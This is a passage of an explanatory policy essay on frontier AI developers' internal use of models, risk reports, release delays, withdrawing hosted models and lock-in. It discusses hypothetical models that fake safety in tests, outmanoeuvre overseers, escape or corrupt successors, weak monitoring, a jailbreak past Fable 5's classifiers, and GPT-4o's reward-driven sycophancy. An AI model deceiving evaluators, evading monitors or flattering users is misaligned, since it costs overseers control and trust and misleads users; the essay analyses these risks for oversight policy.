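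In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. Each researcher's agents ran for a combined average of about 46 hours a day. Nobody can read through that much work in a day, so software has to do most of the supervision.

OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month, as Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. At that pace, use would grow eightfold in the three months after a risk report is finished. Yearly reports would be far too infrequent, and even a new report for each new model might miss a large change in how staff use the old one.

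The success rates should be read with some caution. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so OpenAI's researchers may simply have learned which tasks to delegate. Interviewees also complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra.

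Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude led, which it estimates rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

The best outside evidence on whether all this speeds up progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated from a combined index of benchmarks that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing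 the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

This was not a controlled experiment, and the index covers well-specified tasks, which agents do best. But the result makes a large hidden speed-up more than a theoretical concern. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

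Restrictions on internal use would substantially reduce a developer's productivity. OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. That figure overstates the productivity lost to most precautions, because a developer that holds back its newest model can still use the previous one. But it explains why a company might accept a long delay to a public launch more readily than a short delay to its own use.

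### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has published such assessments since October 2025. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), put the risk from misaligned models at very low but not fully negligible. The February 2026 report argued that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research was very low, and METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

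The next report came out on 14 August and covered February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the 186-page report, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic kept its "low" rating for automated research but was less confident in it, because the best tests had become too easy for its models.

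*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's verdict on the misalignment rating on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

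Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

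If the risk is low because a model's capabilities are weak, that reassurance becomes less useful with each more capable model. A developer with excellent monitoring could use a stronger model and remain fairly safe, but a developer that relies on its model's limitations has to know when they disappear. Anthropic says it might not know, because its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes and may recognize tests more often than it thinks.

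The company's controls also lapsed. thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists an episode from the August report in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources and nobody was monitoring them. thezvi also mentions an eleven-month gap in one of the filters against chemical and biological misuse, which Anthropic did not notice at the time.

Anthropic reviews much of its models' activity inside the company afterwards and blocks other actions before they take effect. This division is sensible if it separates reversible actions from irreversible ones. If a review flags a bad code change an hour late, an engineer can still remove it, but a late flag can't undo an agent sending the weights to a server abroad. A developer that can't check every action in advance should start with the irreversible ones.

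METR reviewed the report's section on automated research separately, with much more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but adds that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for research automation by then. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version of Anthropic's report said AI had not yet made the company's research twice as fast, while the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and said the true figure might be higher.

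Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about the speed-up, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason to keep research methods secret, but the redactions mean that the public has to take METR's word for the conclusions. Governments may need to see evidence that no company will publish.

### From first internal use to public release: the Mythos case

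The history of Claude Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how far the public can fall behind.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Time since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff began to use an early version | – |
| 7 April | Anthropic announced the model and gave access to selected cybersecurity partners | 6 weeks |
| 9 June | Anthropic launched a different model, Fable 5, to the public, and withdrew it three days later on a US government order | 15 weeks |
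| 1 July | Fable 5 returned to the public | 18 weeks |

In its later report on distillation, Anthropic still described both Mythos Preview and a newer model, Mythos 5, as closed to the public. Ordinary customers instead got Fable 5, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes as a general-release model with safeguards against hacking.

Anthropic was also using newer models by then. On 15 July no customer had access to its most capable model, which is named only as "Model 2" in the risk report. According to thezvi, Model 2 was about a month of progress ahead on one index, a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

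A faster pace of research makes any delay before release matter more. At 1.9 times the 2024 pace, a developer makes as much progress in four months as it would have made in about seven and a half months at the old pace. METR's interval would put this figure at six to eleven months. A customer or regulator who judges the state of AI by the models on sale could therefore be most of a year behind, measured at the 2024 pace, after a four-month delay.

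### Can delaying public release do harm?

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Project (the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*), tentatively argues that checks at public release can make things worse. It is about the risk that an AI system, or a few people who control one, could seize power. The essay was written about four months after Mythos entered internal use, and its author expects that they could change their mind.

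In this argument, a developer uses a model to do AI research and so builds a stronger one. If the stronger model isn't able or inclined to take over, the developer uses it for research too, and the cycle repeats. Eventually this produces a model that could take over if released to the public. Its goals will depend on the models that built it, so if one of those was misaligned, the decisive mistake happened inside the company, perhaps several generations earlier.

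A check at release would probably fail at that point. The model might pretend to be safe during tests, or outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it. Competitors and customers would press for a launch. Even if the developer refused to release the model, it might escape or somebody might steal it.

Delaying a model's public release has drawbacks. Researchers, officials and voters can't respond to abilities they have never seen, and a small group keeps the most powerful tools to itself. Outside safety researchers have to study weaker models. According to the essay, giving access to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, probably doesn't recover most of the benefits of public release. The essay recommends delaying release only if the developer also slows down development and its own use. For models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, it recommends that companies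 release them to the public before using them for research.

The essay's examples include the US government's decision to restrict the public release of GPT-5.6. Such a restriction widens the gap between public and internal use, because the developer can keep using the model while customers can't. The export controls on Fable were a partial exception, since they may have delayed internal use as well, though not development. The essay raises the same concern about proposals to make developers pay for serious harm. Internal use seldom harms outsiders directly, so a developer facing such a law might delay the public release and change nothing else.

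### The case for delay

Public release gives the model to people no employer has vetted. A developer has a few thousand staff and can investigate any of them, while a popular hosted model has millions of users, some of them criminals. The essay acknowledges that holding back the first models with real potential for catastrophic misuse would probably reduce the danger in the short term. It describes current models, including Mythos, as posing little risk of a global catastrophe. But a wave of attacks on hospitals would still be a serious harm, even if the world recovered from it.

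Delay also gives defenders time. The skill needed to find a software flaw is the same whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it, so if only software firms have the model for six weeks, they can repair flaws before attackers can use it to find them. This works only if the firms use the time and the developer sets a date or a condition for the next stage of release. Delay may help less with biological weapons, because attack is probably easier than defence. But a model can refuse dangerous biological requests without obstructing many legitimate users, which makes an early release with strong refusals more acceptable for that risk.

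Rivals also benefit from a public launch, because they can distil the model or use it for their own research. The essay describes this as perhaps the biggest drawback of its advice, because a closer race leaves every developer less time for safety. Developers can try to block the use of public models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot suggest that a determined rival would get around some of these blocks.

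Delaying the launch could also delay work inside the company. OpenAI's response to Astra in August restricted internal work as well as the release. The essay allows for this, but argues that people who support launch delays for that reason should say so.

### Which assumptions decide the question?

In the earlier two-period example, waiting one period was worth 9 and hosting at once was worth 15, but nobody used the model during the wait. Now suppose the developer can also use it for AI research in the first period. Research use brings a benefit of 3 and, if the model is dangerous, a loss of 100, for instance because the model corrupts its successor. With a 10% chance of danger, the expected loss is 10, so research use lowers the total by 7. The last two columns differ in how much harm a dangerous model does in public use before the developer withdraws it.

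| Choice in the first period | Public harm of 40 | Public harm of 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Host the model and use it for research | 8 | −2 |
| Use it for research only | 2 | 2 |
| Host it but keep it out of research | 15 | 5 |
| Leave it unused | 9 | 9 |

When public harm is limited to 40, postponing the launch while research continues lowers the value from 8 to 2, which is the situation the essay warns about. When public harm could reach 140, the same delay raises the value from −2 to 2. Launching and postponing have equal value at a public harm of 100. In both columns, though, the developer does better by keeping the model out of research, because postponing the launch doesn't reduce the danger inside the company.

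That result depends on the assumed loss of 100. If the loss from internal use were below 30, the research would be worth doing. METR's reviews suggest that Anthropic's July models were below some such threshold, and agents that fail more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks are not close to running a laboratory alone. But the models' abilities and the amount they are used are both rising quickly, and METR was not confident that Anthropic would notice when the threshold was crossed.

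The dispute therefore depends on whether models will be able to do AI research with little human help before they can help outsiders commit mass murder or disable infrastructure. Someone who expects the misuse first should accept a temporary gap between internal and public models, while someone who expects research automation first should put the strictest checks before internal use. The answer also depends on whether defenders make good use of a delay, and on whether public access leads governments to act, which the essay assumes but does not demonstrate.

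Neither side's assumptions justify treating all internal use alike. An accountant at Tarnbeck who asks Alder to tidy a spreadsheet creates about as much risk as a customer doing the same. An agent that edits the training code for the next model, or that monitors other agents, could cause harm that Tarnbeck discovers only after it has built a successor. The company should require at least as much evidence for that kind of work as for a public launch. If Tarnbeck postpones the launch because Alder might break into other people's networks, it should also explain why Alder can safely keep working in the company's own network.

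## Does the ability to withdraw a hosted model justify lighter precaution?

In December Tarnbeck has to decide how much evidence of safety it needs before it opens Alder to the public. Its engineers argue that it needs less evidence than it would need to publish the weights. Because Tarnbeck keeps the weights, it can watch how people use Alder, close accounts, patch faults and, if necessary, withdraw the model.

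Anthropic relied partly on this argument when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. It expected users to find jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. It wrote at the launch that it probably could not prevent even universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of dangerous abilities. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

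The two-period example also supports the engineers, but only by assuming that withdrawal limits the loss from a dangerous model to 40. Whether that is realistic depends on how much of the harm withdrawal can stop, and how soon.

### What withdrawal leaves behind

Withdrawing a hosted model stops further use but does not undo the effects of earlier use. If Alder has given an attacker a list of unpatched software flaws, the attacker still has the list. A company that used Alder to write its payroll system still runs that code, including any mistakes in it. Rivals keep any models they have distilled from Alder, and a patient who stopped taking a medicine on Alder's advice may already be in hospital.

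A provider that keeps good records can repair some of this. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to investigate attacks that spread over many requests. With such records, a provider can identify who received a dangerous answer and warn the likely victims. After 30 days it has usually deleted them, so it may be unable to trace a harm discovered later. Customers also give up some privacy, and Anthropic admits that the policy has real costs for its business.

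Withdrawal therefore works well against harms that need continued use, such as a fraud that depends on thousands of new, persuasive messages, but badly against harms that need only a few good answers. If Alder gives someone a usable method for making a pathogen, withdrawing the model prevents it from giving the method to anyone else, but the first person still has it.

### Why detection matters more than the off switch

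A simple formula gives the harm done before a withdrawal takes effect:

harm = rate of harm × (detection time + decision time + shutdown time)

Suppose criminals use Alder for two successful frauds a day. Tarnbeck takes 10 days to notice, 3 days to decide what to do and half a day to shut the model down. In those 13.5 days, the criminals commit 2 × 13.5 = 27 frauds. The table shows what Tarnbeck would gain by speeding up each step.

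| Change | Total delay (days) | Frauds | Frauds prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 27 | – |
| Instant shutdown | 13 | 26 | 1 |
| Instant decision | 10.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Detection in 5 days | 8.5 | 17 | 10 |

Instant shutdown would prevent only one fraud, because shutdown is already the shortest delay. Detection can also take far longer than ten days. If it took eleven months, as with the gap in one of Anthropic's misuse filters, the total would be nearly 680 frauds.

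Misuse may also grow as a jailbreak spreads. If the rate starts at two frauds a day and doubles every five days, about 79 frauds occur over the same 13.5 days. An instant shutdown would prevent about 6 of them, so the off switch matters more than before. Halving the detection time, however, would prevent about 47.

The formula also gives the delay at which hosting becomes worth no more than waiting. If the 27 frauds make up the loss of 40 in the two-period example, the loss reaches the break-even point of 100 after about 34 days at the constant rate. Tarnbeck's engineers are therefore assuming that the company will notice a serious fault and act on it within about a month.

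### The GPT-4o rollback

One of the best-documented rollbacks followed OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model excessively flattering, or sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

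A few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Releasing a model to a few people first usually helps, but it failed here because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery.

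The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a five-day fault could affect many people.

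The change to the system prompt shows why a provider should not wait for a complete remedy. In the fraud example, if a rough patch on the tenth day cut the rate from two frauds a day to one every two days, the remaining three and a half days would produce about 2 frauds instead of 7. The patch would prevent five times as many frauds as an instant shutdown would.

OpenAI could act quickly because the fault was easy to notice and it had an earlier version to restore. A hacker who has found a jailbreak, by contrast, will try to hide it. Even after the rollback, OpenAI decided to ask for more evidence before launch instead of relying on rollbacks. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional trial phase for some updates and committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when the ratings looked good.

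### How the government had Fable 5 withdrawn

The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 was faster and much more disputed. Anthropic launched it on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which was open only to selected partners. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers looked for dangerous requests and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a reward programme without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the US government about the launch several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

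Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past the safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day, Thursday 11 June.

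At 1 p.m. on Friday, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat, according to Axios' source at the company. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain them.

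The order did not cover Americans. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic had seen found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask.

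Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that three weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

Officials disagreed. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the fault or pausing access. According to Fortune (2026), White House officials said they turned to export controls only after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. An official also said that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, which cites Politico.

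Both sides may be right about the facts. The agency could have confirmed that the jailbreak worked, while Anthropic tested whether it gave an attacker anything new. Anthropic has published more evidence on the second question than the government has, though the company had an obvious interest in the result. Still, officials did not have those test results on 12 June, and a bypass found within days of launch was a reason to look for worse ones.

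A short suspension can be worthwhile even if the alarm is probably false. In the two-period example, if each period is a year, suspending the model for 18 days loses about half a unit of benefit. If suspension would prevent a loss of 40 units when the alarm is real, it is worthwhile as long as more than about one alarm in eighty is real. This calculation leaves out the disruption to customers, which Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned could affect any company whose software called the models automatically.

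### The terms for Fable's return

On 26 June, Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes the letter in which Lutnick credited "significant progress" in daily talks. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

According to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. It also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

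The technical fix was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

### A fast shutdown and a poor decision process

The table compares the delays in the two withdrawals. The times are approximate. For Fable 5, they start at Amazon's finding because nobody has reported any harm from the jailbreak.

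| | GPT-4o update | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to discovery | 3 days | 2 days or less |
| Discovery to decision | A day or less | 1 day |
| Decision to end of service | 1 day | Under 5 hours |
| Who decided | OpenAI | The US government |
| What users had instead | The previous version | Other models, for 18 days |

Anthropic took less than five hours to switch off a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so the engineers are right that a hosted model can be withdrawn quickly. The jailbreak was also discovered quickly, but only because Amazon was looking for faults and reported what it found. A criminal who had found the same jailbreak would have kept quiet, and the case doesn't show how soon Anthropic's monitoring would have caught them.

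The decision to order the shutdown was the weakest part of the withdrawal. The government demanded a shutdown within 90 minutes, which left little time to check whether other models could do the same things. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, said that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that the letter was based on a phone call and said that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. But the government has not published its assessment of Fable 5, so outsiders can't judge it.

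The government also lacked a suitable legal power. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed export controls for models that people use over the internet. A nationality rule was a clumsy response to a jailbreak, and it also cut off Americans, whom the order did not mention. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set by statute.

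The two sides had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first of these. Agreeing on a scale before the next alarm would make the decision faster and easier to defend.

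### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to give the government a purpose-built power. In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they complain that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Fable 5.

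The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security require large providers to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version, and whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

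Providers would report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The term includes sabotage of a shutdown, concealment from monitoring, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. After such an incident, the department could order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. A provider could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but would have to obey in the meantime or face fines of up to $20 million a day. The provider would also have to preserve the weights, so a mistaken shutdown could be reversed.

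This is a better process than a private letter with a 90-minute warning, but the duty to keep an off switch addresses only the shortest of the three delays. Fifteen days is also a long time to wait for a report. In the fraud example, 30 more frauds would occur in that time if the provider did nothing until the government stepped in.

The bill might not have covered either of the incidents its sponsors cite. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes events during structured testing and applies only to systems a company offers to others, while the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. In the Fable 5 case, nobody has reported a death, large losses or a model out of control, so the government would have had to argue that a jailbreak Amazon found while testing was a loss-of-control incident.

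The bill's revenue test could also exempt new models. The bill covers systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing, but only if the provider earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A model launched in June has no revenue from the year before, so unless the department treats it as part of an older product, the duty would not apply in the months when the least is known about the model. The department could correct this, since the bill directs it to update the definitions every year.

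Open-weight models are mostly outside the bill. It applies to companies that offer a model through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", which on a natural reading leaves out a company that only publishes weights. Lieu confirms in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, and calls them a difficult problem. For these models, a duty to keep an off switch would amount to a ban on publishing the weights, which may be why the sponsors left them out. But a developer could then escape the duty by choosing the form of release that is hardest to undo.

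Lieu's defence of the bill resembles the argument of Tarnbeck's engineers. He says the bill would not slow companies down as they build models and would only ensure that someone can shut down a model that turns out to have a catastrophic flaw. He compares this to crash testing, but carmakers crash-test a car before they sell it. The bill is more like a power to recall cars, which regulators use in addition to crash tests.

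In late November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu was pressing for a vote before the end of the year. A separate Senate bill, which would leave companies in control of the switch, stalled in September when Senator Rand Paul objected to passing it without a full debate. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he worried doctors might have to build a kill switch into software for prescribing drugs. The House bill's cost and revenue tests would exempt most such products.

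### When can a provider launch on weaker evidence?

Tarnbeck's engineers are right about many of Alder's possible faults. If Alder flatters people or gives clumsy legal advice, the harm is spread across many small incidents, users complain within days, and most of the harm stops when Tarnbeck patches the model. Months of extra testing for such faults would probably do the public more harm than good.

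The engineers are wrong when it comes to Alder's skill at finding software vulnerabilities, because attackers would hide what they were doing, might need only a few sessions and would keep what they found. Before launch, Tarnbeck should have good evidence that its safeguards block this use, including tests in which skilled people tried hard to get past them. It can accept somewhat weaker evidence than it would need to publish the weights, because it can still improve the safeguards and cut off later attackers. If a single case would be a disaster, the ability to withdraw the model justifies very little relaxation of precaution.

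Even for the milder faults, the argument holds only if Tarnbeck can keep the weights secure and its customers can manage without Alder for a while. Tarnbeck also has to write criteria for suspending the model before the launch, and then keep someone on duty with the authority to suspend it.

A provider that asks for lighter checks because it can withdraw its model should have to show how quickly it would do so. A regulator could have testers misuse the model from ordinary accounts, without warning the provider's monitoring staff, and measure how long the staff take to notice, decide and act. If the staff notice within two days, the provider has a good case for launching on weaker evidence about the kinds of misuse tested. If they have noticed nothing after a month, the provider should have to show before launch that those kinds of misuse are unlikely to succeed.

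## Can dependence on a model make its withdrawal impractical?

By April, four months after its launch, Alder plans the nurses' shifts for a group of twelve hospitals. Tarnbeck can still switch Alder off in an afternoon, but the hospitals would then have to find another model, rewrite the software that sends it staff records and check that the new rotas work. The money, time and trouble of moving from one product to another are called switching costs. Lock-in occurs when these costs are high enough to keep customers with a product they would otherwise leave.

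Economists usually worry about lock-in because it lets a seller raise prices. It also makes a provider or regulator reluctant to withdraw a dangerous model, because every customer would have to switch at once. Switching tends to get harder over time. In December the hospitals had three planners who could draw up a rota by hand. If two leave and nobody replaces them, a shutdown could leave wards without a workable rota for weeks. Tarnbeck may also have signed a contract that makes it pay for every day Alder is unavailable.

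In the two-period example, hosting was worth 15, assuming that withdrawing a dangerous model loses only its second period of benefit. If withdrawal also imposes a switching cost *S*, and the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, hosting is worth 15 − 0.1*S*. At *S* = 60 it is worth 9, no more than waiting.

Suppose also that leaving a dangerous model in service would raise the loss from 40 to 200, as publication would. Withdrawal then prevents a further loss of 160 but loses 10 units of benefit plus *S*, so it is no longer worthwhile once *S* exceeds 150. The developer then leaves the model running, and hosting is worth 0, the same as publishing the weights. A real provider might leave the model running at a lower *S*, because it hears from angry customers directly and bears only part of the harm to strangers.

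### The removal and return of GPT-4o

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and that it remained ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from most users' accounts. Willison (2025) noted that users got no notice period. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said that OpenAI wanted to simplify the choice of models for its 700 million weekly users and was not trying to save money (TechBriefly, 2025).

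Users began protesting within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to bring the model back for subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could choose it again. He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models had improved in personality and creative work. If the 0.1% is a share of all ChatGPT users, it understates demand, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept access to it until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. Digital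 Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that developers can still use some versions through the API until 14 January 2027.

Wu found that posting under the hashtag peaked around the February retirement, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. The protest had therefore delayed the withdrawal by about six months. That delay was a minor inconvenience when OpenAI wanted a shorter list of models, but it would be a long time to leave a dangerous model in service.

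There was some reason to worry about GPT-4o. OpenAI said that GPT-5 improved on it partly by reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) mentions eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The OECD's AI-generated summary gives the lawsuits as a reason for GPT-4o's retirement, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention them.

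OpenAI had also found a partial remedy while GPT-4o was still available. In September 2025 Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. This kept GPT-4o out of some of its riskiest uses without withdrawing it from everyone, though many users resented the switching.

### Why users fought for it

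*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or similar tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment. One user had named the model Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments in Japanese and English that were similarly mixed. One person cried all morning, while another found the new model's performance uneven.

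Posts that complained about losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% versus 14.9%). Lai presents this as an association, so the finding doesn't establish that a gentler removal would have prevented the protest. The posts also came from only 381 accounts.

Wu's larger collection covers eight months and 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship and 28% said there was no equivalent substitute. The 6,270 accounts amount to fewer than one for every 100,000 weekly ChatGPT users. People also complained elsewhere, but a fairly small share of a model's users may be enough to delay its withdrawal.

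*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its retirement. This could happen without any scheming by the model. If developers train models to please people, people may most strongly defend the models that are best at pleasing them.

### How much notice OpenAI gives now

OpenAI has since given ChatGPT users more warning, though the amount varies. The dates in the table come from The Decoder (2026) for GPT-4.5 and o3, and from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

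| Model leaving ChatGPT | Notice | Date of removal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | None | 7 August 2025 |
| GPT-4o, final retirement | 15 days | 13 February 2026 |
| GPT-4.5 | 30 days | 27 June 2026 |
| o3 | 90 days | 26 August 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 days | 23 December 2026 (planned) |

*OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that the loss of GPT-5.6 drew complaints despite a month's notice, and that some users consider the model better than its replacement.

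Companies that build software on OpenAI's models get longer notice before a model is withdrawn. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may be withdrawn with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI can act faster if safety or compliance requires it. The protest probably didn't lead to this practice, since OpenAI was already giving developers six months' notice of some retirements in April 2025.

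### What surveys of companion use can tell us

Altman acknowledged in February 2026 that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept" (Fortune, 2026). A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). Among American adults who use the internet, 27% have significant emotional or social uses for AI (Elon University, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, 2026). A survey by the Christian organisation Young Life in 11 countries found that most young people with an AI companion confided in it more easily than in some friends or relatives (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026).

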